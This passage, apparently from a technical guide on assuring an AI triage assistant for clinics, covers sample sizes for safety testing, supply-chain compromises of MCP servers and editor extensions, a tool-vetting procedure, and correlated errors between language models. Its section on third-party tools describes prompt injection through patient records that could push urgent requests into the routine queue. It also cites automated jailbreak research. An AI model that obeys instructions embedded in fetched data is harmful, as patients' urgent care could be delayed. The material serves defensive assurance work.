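Each configuration needs many requests, because a model may sort 99 urgent messages correctly and miss the next. If the assistant fails on a share p of urgent requests, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

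p ≈ 3/n

After 300 urgent requests without a failure, the integrator can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the system would still handle all 300 without a failure about one time in twenty. A single failure among the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The integrator's top claim allows 1 failure in 10,000 urgent requests, so supporting it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The integrator's earlier test used only 5,000 old requests. If one in twenty was urgent, the test included only 250 relevant requests, and even a perfect result would support only a failure rate below 1.2 per cent. Splitting trials between configurations further weakens the evidence for each one. If the integrator spreads 300 trials evenly over six configurations, each gets 50, and 50 trials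 without a failure support only a failure rate below 6 per cent.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Ten rewordings of one message about chest pain are closer to one trial than to ten. Testing models A and B separately and multiplying their failure rates would require fewer trials, but this works only if the two models fail independently of each other.

### Failures that these tests miss

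Some failures need a trigger so rare that no practical test would include it by chance. If the assistant misreads a date only on the night when the clocks change, thousands of trials in June won't reveal the error. The hazard analysis helps more here than extra trials, because an engineer who thinks of the clock change can test it on purpose.

An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, so the rule of three doesn't apply to attacks. Somebody who wants to be seen sooner can try one wording after another until the assistant marks a sore throat as urgent, and then share the wording with others. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested agents built for scientific work with an automated attack that similarly revises its prompts as it goes. The same agent software made one model far easier to attack than it was on its own and another somewhat harder. So the integrator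 can't rely on the provider's figures for attacks either and has to let testers attack the assembled product. A malicious connector would need separate checks.

Finally, a test may not reproduce the conditions in which the system is used. Most safety tests are short, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models respond less safely as a hostile conversation goes on. On one prompt, the model GPT-OSS-20B gave safe responses 46 per cent of the time at the eleventh turn and 28 per cent in much longer conversations. This decline matters little for a form that patients fill in once, but it would matter if the integrator let them chat with the assistant. Bench tests also leave out busy receptionists and recent changes at clinics, such as renamed appointment slots. The integrator could get closer to these conditions by running a month-long shadow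 trial at a few clinics, in which the assistant sorts live requests while staff still read every request and make the bookings themselves.

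## Checking third-party tools, plug-ins and connectors

A month-long shadow trial shows how the booking assistant behaves with the connectors installed that month. It doesn't test an update that the records connector's supplier might release a week later, or what could happen if someone stole the connector's password. Before connecting an outside tool, the integrator has to find out who made it, limit what it can access and make sure somebody can switch it off.

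### How a tool can harm the system that calls it

A tool can do its job correctly and also do harm. The MCP server postmark-mcp, downloaded about 1,500 times a week, handled email for AI assistants. In version 1.0.16, its developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, the copying went on for months before the security company Koi raised the alarm. A tester who checked only whether each email reached the right person would have passed the new version.

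Download numbers are weak evidence that a tool is safe. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes a code editor extension that was harmless when it appeared in October 2025 on Open VSX, an open marketplace for such add-ons. A day later, after 14,000 recorded downloads, its publisher replaced it with a version that let an outsider control the user's computer. The researcher who reported the extension thinks somebody had probably inflated the count so that it would rank higher in search results.

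Even a tool with no malicious code can deliver malicious instructions. A language model can't reliably distinguish the text a tool returns from the integrator's instructions, so anyone who can write text that the tool will fetch can try to steer the model. This is called prompt injection. For example, a patient's record contains letters from other hospitals and messages from the patient. If one of these included a sentence addressed to AI software, the records connector would pass it on unchanged, as its specification requires.

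The damage such a sentence could do depends on what the system can do after the model has processed it. The booking assistant's models only return a classification, and ordinary software makes the booking, so the sentence couldn't make the assistant email a patient's file to a stranger. It could still put an urgent request in the routine queue, and model B receives the same text as model A. The integrator can filter out obvious cases and send them to a receptionist, but some will get past the filter, so limiting what the models can do is the more dependable defence.

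Excessive permissions make other failures worse. At the technology company Chainstack, an MCP server in the test environment required no login and had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. An attacker who entered through the test environment later reached parts of the live system and queried a customer database, according to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026).

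Tools also hold credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that let them act on someone's behalf, and a thief can use these without touching the tool again. An employee of the hosting company Vercel used an AI tool from a small firm called Context.ai. Attackers broke into Context.ai, took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into some of Vercel's systems (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026). Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a list of Vercel's contracts would not have included the tool.

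A tool can change after the integrator has approved it. An MCP server sends the host a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. The supplier can rewrite the description without changing the tool's name or code. The packages the tool depends on can also change, and someone else can take over the server's web address if the supplier stops paying for it.

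### What measurements of MCP servers show

OX Security, which sells security software, examined 15,465 MCP servers from five public registries and described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The servers used only 5,095 different hostnames, about 2.3 per cent of which no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would receive requests from every AI system still set up to use the old server. Another 0.45 per cent, or about 23 hostnames, sent traffic through services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet.

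OX also found that 15.6 per cent of the hostnames led to computers outside the United States. This matters to an American company with rules about where its data may go, but a European clinic might worry more about the other 84.4 per cent. None of OX's figures measures the share of servers that are malicious or have exploitable flaws, but they support its more general complaint that anyone can publish a server and that the marketplaces don't vet what they list.

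*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes how another security company, Corelight, tested pinning, which an integrator can control. Pinning means fixing the exact version of a program so that it doesn't change without permission. Corelight had pinned an MCP server to one release on an administrator's computer, and nobody touched the configuration for five weeks. In that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

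The pin had fixed only the version of the server itself. The launcher that started the server ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the server depends on. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched the latest versions of those packages from the public directory. Any malicious package would have run with the administrator's credentials. In one week, the MCP servers on that computer connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

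Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method would fetch dependencies from a public directory at each launch, installation or build. The sample is small and not random, so it does not show that two thirds of all MCP servers have this weakness. An integrator can repeat the test on its own connectors by saving the list of installed packages each day and comparing the lists.

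Trend Micro, which also sells security products, looked for MCP servers that outsiders could reach. Its *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors* reports 492 with no client authentication or encryption, and its later article *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed servers nearly tripled within months. All three companies profit when customers worry about MCP, which is a reason to prefer reproducible findings, such as Corelight's list of packages, to broad warnings.

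### LiteLLM and the TeamPCP campaign

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that translates requests into the formats of more than 100 language models, much like the booking assistant's gateway library. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM by infecting Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into a finished release. The pipeline downloaded the infected copy on 24 March without verifying its digital identifier, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*.

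The group used secret tokens obtained through the infected scanner to publish tampered versions of LiteLLM in the public directory of Python packages. Digitec's *Trivy Hack* reports that the tampering went unnoticed for about 40 minutes. By then many companies had installed the malicious code, which collected keys to cloud services, servers and AI platforms.

Two security firms, CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, later examined the stolen data and found credentials from about 2,500 companies. That figure covers a campaign against several software projects, so some of the credentials may not have been stolen through LiteLLM. Nearly five months after the attack, some of the stolen keys still worked, even though affected organisations had announced that they had replaced them all. According to a CloudSEK report covered by Business Standard, copied credentials can remain usable for months even if the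 malicious package is removed within minutes.

LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected the infected copy of the scanner if it had compared the copy's hash with that of a known good version. LiteLLM's users could not have made that check, but they could have protected themselves by installing packages only from a lock file with hashes, because a release that appeared that morning would not have matched. Users who had already installed the tampered version had to replace every key the gateway could read. For the booking assistant, this would include the keys to both models.

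### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and runs a marketplace for extensions. On 29 October 2026 the marketplace delivered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Cursor later traced the attack to a key it had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others. Fireworks had exposed the key, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

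The key gave the attacker only read access to a store of shared data. But the store held records of programming sessions, mostly from 2025, and some still contained credentials, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used these to enter Cursor's internal services and found another credential for the cache that supplied the marketplace. The attacker then put the tampered extension there.

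The extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. It tried to set up a permanent remote login on each developer's computer. This failed on most Windows and Mac machines because the malicious code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Uninstalling the extension did not remove the programs it had left behind.

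Comparing the tampered copy of the extension with the one that Anthropic published elsewhere would have exposed the difference. A monitor that raised an alarm when a programming extension changed remote login settings would also have caught the tampering, because such an extension has no reason to change them. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the tampered copy carried the extension's genuine identifier.

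The security firm Phorion, which reported the attack, first named the wrong marketplace. It corrected the mistake on 31 October and added a second affected version, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*. A company that had recorded each extension's source, version and installation date, rather than only the name "Claude Code", could have identified the machines at risk under either the original or the corrected report without inspecting them all.

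### Mittwald's MCP server

Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. An attacker found a flaw in it and stole session tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. A thief with a token doesn't need the password or the second login step. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that each token gave access to every project its owner could open.

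The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026 and then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October he registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed eight days later, on 4 November, and switched off the server. The company counted 56 compromised customer projects and cancelled all tokens.

Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, because some steps were only seconds apart. In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (2026), Martin points out that ordinary scripts also work faster than people. Either way, a company that needs a day to cancel its tokens would be too slow.

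It is hard to say which review would have found the flaw, because by 13 November Mittwald had not disclosed what it was, or whether it lay in the company's own code or in an MCP library, according to *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026). But a check of permissions would have limited the damage. A thief could have done much less with a token that worked for only one project or allowed only reading. Customers could have asked about token permissions before they connected their assistants, even without knowing of any flaw.

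### The admission procedure

An integrator can apply the same six steps to every outside tool. Following them in order avoids spending time on later steps when a tool fails an early one.

To check a tool's provenance, the integrator establishes who made it, where the official copy is and whether its own copy matches. The integrator follows the link to the package from the supplier's website, because searching a marketplace can lead to an impostor. In *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, Koi reports that several code editors recommended extensions under names nobody had registered. Koi registered one of the names and uploaded a clearly labelled placeholder, which it says people installed more than 500 times.

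A link from the package to a respected project's source code is weak evidence that the package is genuine, since Pluto Security (2026) found copycat extensions that included such links. An attacker who steals a publishing token can also release a malicious version from the genuine account. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) describes how developers accidentally left such tokens in public code. The integrator therefore also compares the file's hash or signature with the one the supplier publishes through another channel. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the integrator can't verify which code is running, because it may differ from the published source.

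The integrator lists what the tool needs to read and change, then checks what the tool's credentials allow. The integrator should remove any permissions the tool doesn't need. Credentials that expire within hours are better than permanent ones, and a tool that only reads should have read-only credentials.

Corelight's method for pinning the whole dependency tree worked for all five servers the team tried it on. The team fixed each server to one exact version of its code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. An integrator should also save the approved tool descriptions and block any tool whose description has changed. This check also works for remote servers, whose code the integrator can't pin.

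The tool should run under its own account, isolated from other software, and connect only to the addresses it needs. Limiting connections can stop a program that contacts an unfamiliar server, but it could not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent hidden copies of messages through ordinary email. If a tool sends messages, the integrator also needs to check the recipients.

The log should record every call, the version that made it and where the data went. It must not contain credentials, because the attacker got into Cursor through stored records. Someone also has to receive the alerts, especially those about actions the tool never needs to take.

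Before a tool goes live, the integrator plans how to disconnect it, replace every credential it could have read, clean the machines it ran on and keep the service going without it. Rehearsing the plan usually reveals something it left out, such as a password that other software also uses.

### The decision on the records connector

The table shows what the integrator finds when it applies the procedure to version 2.1 of the records connector (all details are invented).

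| Step | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Supplier R signs its releases, and the signature is valid | Accept |
| Permissions | The connector only reads histories, but its login can also edit them and open every patient's file | Restrict to a read-only login that opens files only for patients with a current request |
| Pinning | The connector fetches 52 packages again whenever a clinic's server restarts | Restrict to one frozen build for all clinics |
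| Isolation | The connector can contact any internet address | Restrict to the clinic's record system and the integrator's server |
| Logging | The log lists errors but not which files the connector opened | Restrict until the log lists every file |
| Revocation | In a drill, the integrator disconnects 188 clinics in 20 minutes; the other 12 share the connector's password with their billing software | Refuse at the 12 clinics until they create a separate login |

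Overall, the integrator should allow the connector but restrict it, because it provides the history that model A needs and staff would otherwise have to look up each record by hand. If supplier R couldn't work with a read-only login, the integrator should refuse the connector. A faulty or hijacked connector can expose files or mislead the models even if it only reads, but with write access it can also damage the records that doctors use for every other decision, including those for patients who have never used the assistant.

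The finding about pinning also affects how widely the earlier test results apply. The 200 clinics restart their servers on different days, so they could be running dozens of different sets of packages under the same version number. The integrator tested only one of those sets. With a frozen build, every clinic would run the same software that the integrator tested.

Disconnecting the connector can itself cause the hazard. If the integrator's software treats a disconnected connector as one that returned a blank history, model A will keep sorting requests as if no patient had a medical history. The "history unavailable" message that the integrator planned for slow replies therefore has to work for disconnections too. The drill can check this with a few test requests from imaginary patients with serious medical histories.

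The connector could pass all six steps without that repair, because a valid signature and a narrow login don't make its answers correct.

### What vetting costs

Frozen software goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. An attacker who knows about a flaw in an old package will find it in every copy that nobody has updated. If the booking assistant used one frozen build, all 200 clinics would have the same flaw.

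Reviewing updates takes regular work. In Corelight's test, 23 packages changed in five weeks, or nearly five a week for a single server. If each review took half an hour (an invented figure), the integrator would need more than two hours a week for one connector and about seven for all three. A small company might do this for a month and then start approving updates without reading them, so that updates would still be delayed but the company would lose the protection of a review.

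Waiting before installing a new release helps against attacks that somebody else discovers quickly. A one-day delay would have avoided the tampered LiteLLM release, discovered after 40 minutes, and the Claude Code extension, available for 11 hours. It would not have helped against postmark-mcp, whose hidden copying lasted for months. Waiting also depends on other people installing the release first, so it would work less well if everyone did it.

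The same one-day delay leaves a known flaw open when the release is a genuine security fix. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a short review period for new packages and a faster route for urgent, verified security patches. Attackers could try to use the faster route by labelling a malicious release as an urgent fix. The integrator should let urgent fixes skip the waiting period but still check the signature and the list of changed packages.

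James Lagermann, who led Corelight's tests, has his own servers checked for known vulnerabilities every night and affected ones updated the next morning. The integrator could do the same, installing each update at five clinics before the other 195. It could also ask supplier R whether the connector needs all 52 packages, since removing any would leave fewer to review.

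## Estimating how often components fail together

The booking assistant uses model B to catch urgent requests that model A files as routine. Suppose the assistant treats a request as urgent if either model marks it urgent, and each model misses 1 per cent of urgent requests. (All figures for the assistant are invented.) The integrator might multiply the two rates, 0.01 × 0.01, and conclude that only 1 urgent request in 10,000 gets past both models, which is the limit in its top claim.

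The multiplication is valid only if a miss by model A makes a miss by model B no more likely. This condition was not met when the records connector returned a blank history, because neither model received the fact that made the request urgent. Engineers call the failure of several components from one cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can defeat redundancy, which means installing a second component in case the first fails. The nuclear industry led the work on estimating common-cause failures, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975.

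### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 suggests for electronic safety equipment, divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that make every component in the group fail. The remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each component independently. If each of two components fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

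Suppose 10 per cent of each model's misses have a common cause. Then Q is 0.01, β is 0.1, and the probability that both models miss the same urgent request is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081. If the 200 clinics together receive 10,000 urgent requests a day, both models miss about 11 of them, whereas the simple multiplication gives 1.

Nearly all of that total comes from the common causes. A third model of the same kind would reduce the total only from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000, because the common causes would make all three models fail. Halving β would reduce it to 5.9 in 10,000. If β stayed at 10 per cent, the pair would meet the integrator's limit only if each model missed no more than about 1 urgent request in 1,000, a tenth of the current rate.

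The formula assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a software manual, contrasts this with the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for exactly two components failing, exactly three, and so on. The difference doesn't matter for two components, but it would if the integrator used five models and a common cause typically made only three of them fail.

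Analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, says that a group's members are usually similar in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Models A and B have different manufacturers but much else in common.

| Similarity | What models A and B share | How both could miss an urgent request |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The integrator's instructions | The instructions describe repeat requests as usually routine |
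| Input | The records and messaging connectors | The history is blank, or the end of the message is missing |
| Manufacture | Possibly much of their training text | Both interpret an understated symptom as mild |
| Maintenance | The integrator's updates | One mistaken edit goes into both sets of instructions |
| Environment | The gateway and cloud host H | Both models time out, and the software files the request as routine |

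### Measuring beta with paired tests

To estimate β, the integrator gives both models the same urgent requests and counts how often they miss the same ones. The integrator can't get β from the models' separate test scores, even if both providers publish them. Suppose the integrator tests both models on 20,000 urgent requests and gets these results.

| | Model B marks it urgent | Model B misses it |
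|---|---|---|
| Model A marks it urgent | 19,622 | 178 |
| Model A misses it | 178 | 22 |

Each model misses 200 requests, or 1 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would share about 200 × 200 ÷ 20,000 = 2. They share 22, so the joint miss rate P is 0.0011. When both models have the same low miss rate Q,

β ≈ (P − Q²) ÷ (Q − Q²) = 0.0010 ÷ 0.0099 ≈ 0.10

The same expression gives the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. Published error correlations are therefore a rough guide to what β might be.

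The test has to be large because joint misses are rare. With only 1,000 urgent requests, the integrator should expect about one joint miss, and roughly a third of such tests would find none. A team that wanted to believe the components fail independently could easily take finding none as confirmation. Even with 22 joint misses, the plausible range for β is about 6 to 16 per cent, so the safety case should use the upper end.

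The requests also have to pass through the real connectors. In the earlier example, model A missed 1 per cent of urgent requests with a history and 10 per cent of the 15 per cent that arrived without one, or 2.35 per cent overall. If model B does the same, multiplying the two overall rates gives 5.5 joint misses in 10,000. But suppose the models err independently within each of the two kinds of request. The joint miss rate is

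0.85 × 0.01² + 0.15 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0016

or about 16 in 10,000, nearly three times as many. The models have no blind spot in common in this example. They fail together because some requests are harder than others for both of them. A test that supplied every history would never show this, however many requests it included.

The integrator should also read every joint miss and record its cause. If 15 of the 22 involved a blank history, repairing the connector would help far more than replacing model B.

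### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 models on another, called Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. Across all pairs of models on Helm, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

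These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of β. The booking assistant has only one possible wrong answer for an urgent request, so two models that both miss it will always agree. The integrator needs to know how often both models are wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI models err together when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

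To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is their average error correlation. Their main group of ten smaller open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier judges were worth 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than two. The number describes how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

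Language models' errors are also correlated when they forecast events or estimate quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 estimates worth fewer than two independent ones.

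Models can make the same mistake for mundane reasons. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were actually right, and the grading was at fault. In another case, the models gave a reaction's energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Similar conventions could mislead two models that sort a clinic's requests. If "a bit of a tummy ache" usually describes something minor in the text both models learned from, both may sort a request as minor when a stoical farmer uses the phrase for a burst appendix.

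Some results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a large group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The studies used different tasks and measures, and perhaps different model versions, so the two numbers don't contradict each other. But an integrator that used one of them as its β could be wrong by a factor of six, which is a good reason to run its own paired test.

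Shared errors can also spoil that test if a third model decides which of the old requests were truly urgent. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it makes the same mistake. If the third model misses the same urgent requests as models A and B, it will label them as routine, and the joint misses won't appear in the results. The labels should come from clinicians or from what later happened to the patients.

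### What predicts shared errors

A common developer is an obvious but weak sign that two models will fail together. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A common network design (architecture) added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the three datasets with that information. Models of similar size also agreed on wrong answers more often.

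More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. All the features together explained between about a third and three fifths of the variation. One of the closest pairs, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An inventory that records only the supplier's name would list them as independent.

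Newer work suggests that sharing a developer matters even less. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a higher correlation within model families than between them, but the gap was small, at 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on another. Adding a second provider therefore seems to add little independence of judgement, though it may make the service more reliable.

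A difference in capability may buy more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. Suppose the integrator could choose between two checkers for model A, which misses 1 per cent of urgent requests. One is another frontier model that also misses 1 per cent, with an error correlation of 0.42. The other is a small model that misses 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.07. For miss rates Q₁ and Q₂, the joint miss rate is

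Q₁Q₂ + ρ√(Q₁(1 − Q₁)Q₂(1 − Q₂))

This gives about 43 joint misses in 10,000 with the frontier checker and about 20 with the small one. The small checker would leave about half as many urgent requests in the routine queue, even though it is five times worse on its own.

The calculation borrows correlations from a different task with much higher error rates, so it is only a reason to test a small model. The small model would probably also raise more false alarms, and under the assistant's rule one alarm is enough to mark a request urgent. Receptionists who faced hundreds of false alarms a day might begin to ignore the alarms. The rule for combining the models matters as well. On one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3 per cent of the time, and a vote that mixed six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time.

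An integrator can also compare how the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them in pairs, as a zip program would. Two texts compress well together when they share many patterns. After adjusting for which characters the texts contained, they compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Correlated failure beyond chance was 48 per cent lower among the pairs of models whose writing differed most than among those whose writing differed least. The overall association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning), and it held on all ten benchmarks. An integrator could use this method to narrow twenty candidates to three before paying for a large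 paired test.

### Three or more models

Measuring how often each pair of models fails together doesn't determine how often three models all fail together. Suppose each of three models misses 10 of the same 1,000 urgent requests, and every pair shares 3 misses. All three models could miss the same 3 requests, or each pair could share a different 3, so that all three never miss the same request. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

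Chen makes this point in general terms and shows that it matters in practice. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but the gap between the observed and predicted rates grew steadily as he added AI models to the pool.

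His explanation resembles the beta-factor model. Some problems defeat every model, with probability π, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. For m models, the probability that all fail is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change π. A vote or routing scheme that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong, so π limits the scheme's accuracy however many models it uses.

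The question format affects how often models fail together. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, they never all missed the same question. When he removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on 10. When dozens of models choose from listed options, at least one usually picks the right answer, if only by luck. An integrator that relies on multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore greatly underestimate joint failure in a product that writes free text.

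### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors also matter between organisations. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field contains the same variety. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

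In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, and the firm that hires second takes the algorithm's next choice. That firm's own evaluator would have produced an independent ranking, which might have caught a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

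For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates badly, because the rival then leaves better candidates available.

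The result doesn't carry over directly to the booking assistant, because the clinics don't compete for patients. Later work also limits the result for hiring itself. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be as accurate as many separate ones if it combines many algorithms, and in its simulations such a combination did best. That is a fair reply in principle, but it requires algorithms that err independently, and today's leading language models tend not to.

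In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examine how shared failures affect the people whom firms judge. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses similar software, the same person may fail everywhere. They measure this by dividing the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if the decisions were independent. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would produce. For models A and B with β at 10 per cent, the ratio is 10.8.

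That ratio needs careful interpretation because it also depends on how often each model fails. If both models missed 8 per cent of urgent requests and β stayed at 10 per cent, the ratio would be only about 2, because independent models with that miss rate would often fail together anyway. Assessors should therefore report the joint miss rate next to the ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components cause shared failures. Models trained on the same records of borrowers or census respondents generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although both sets of models were equally accurate. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, systems built on one shared model failed on the same pictures less often than systems trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the shared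 model's much broader training kept the systems from learning quirks of the small photograph collection.

Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring problem with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates received many offers and could choose.

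A patient has no such compensation. If both models misread the way she describes pain, they will probably misread her second message too, and moving to another of the 200 clinics won't help. The integrator therefore can't treat her repeated requests as independent chances to catch the error. It could send every second request about the same problem to a receptionist, who is prone to different mistakes.

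### Shared outages and backup providers

Services from separate AI companies can also fail at the same time because they rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, although nothing was wrong with either model. An automatically generated file had grown too large for Cloudflare's software to load. The tampered LiteLLM release had a similar reach because one gateway could hold a company's keys to several AI providers.

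A second provider is still a useful backup against outages. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down for about 13 minutes a year. If 10 per cent of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause such as host H, both would be down for about 4.6 hours. That is about 20 times the figure for independent outages, but the backup still removes nearly nine tenths of the downtime. A backup also helps if a provider withdraws a model, raises its price or suspends the integrator's account.

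Backups work better for outages than for misjudgements because software can detect that a model hasn't answered and switch to another. When model A files an urgent request as routine, the software detects no failure, so it doesn't switch. Only a checker that reads every request can catch that mistake, but a checker has the correlated errors described above.

The booking assistant uses model B both to check model A's sorting and to replace model A when it is down. During an outage, model B does the sorting and nothing checks it, so the miss rate rises from about 11 in 10,000 to 100 in 10,000, while the clinics' screens look normal. The integrator needs either a third model or a rule that receptionists read every request during an outage.

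The backup also needs its own tests with the integrator's instructions and connectors, repeated whenever either model changes, and it gives one more company access to patients' data. It may be overloaded just when the integrator needs it. More than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If one of the three failed, a great many customers could turn to the other two within minutes. An integrator could ask its second provider to reserve capacity and should rehearse the switch at a busy hour.

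### What sharing is good for

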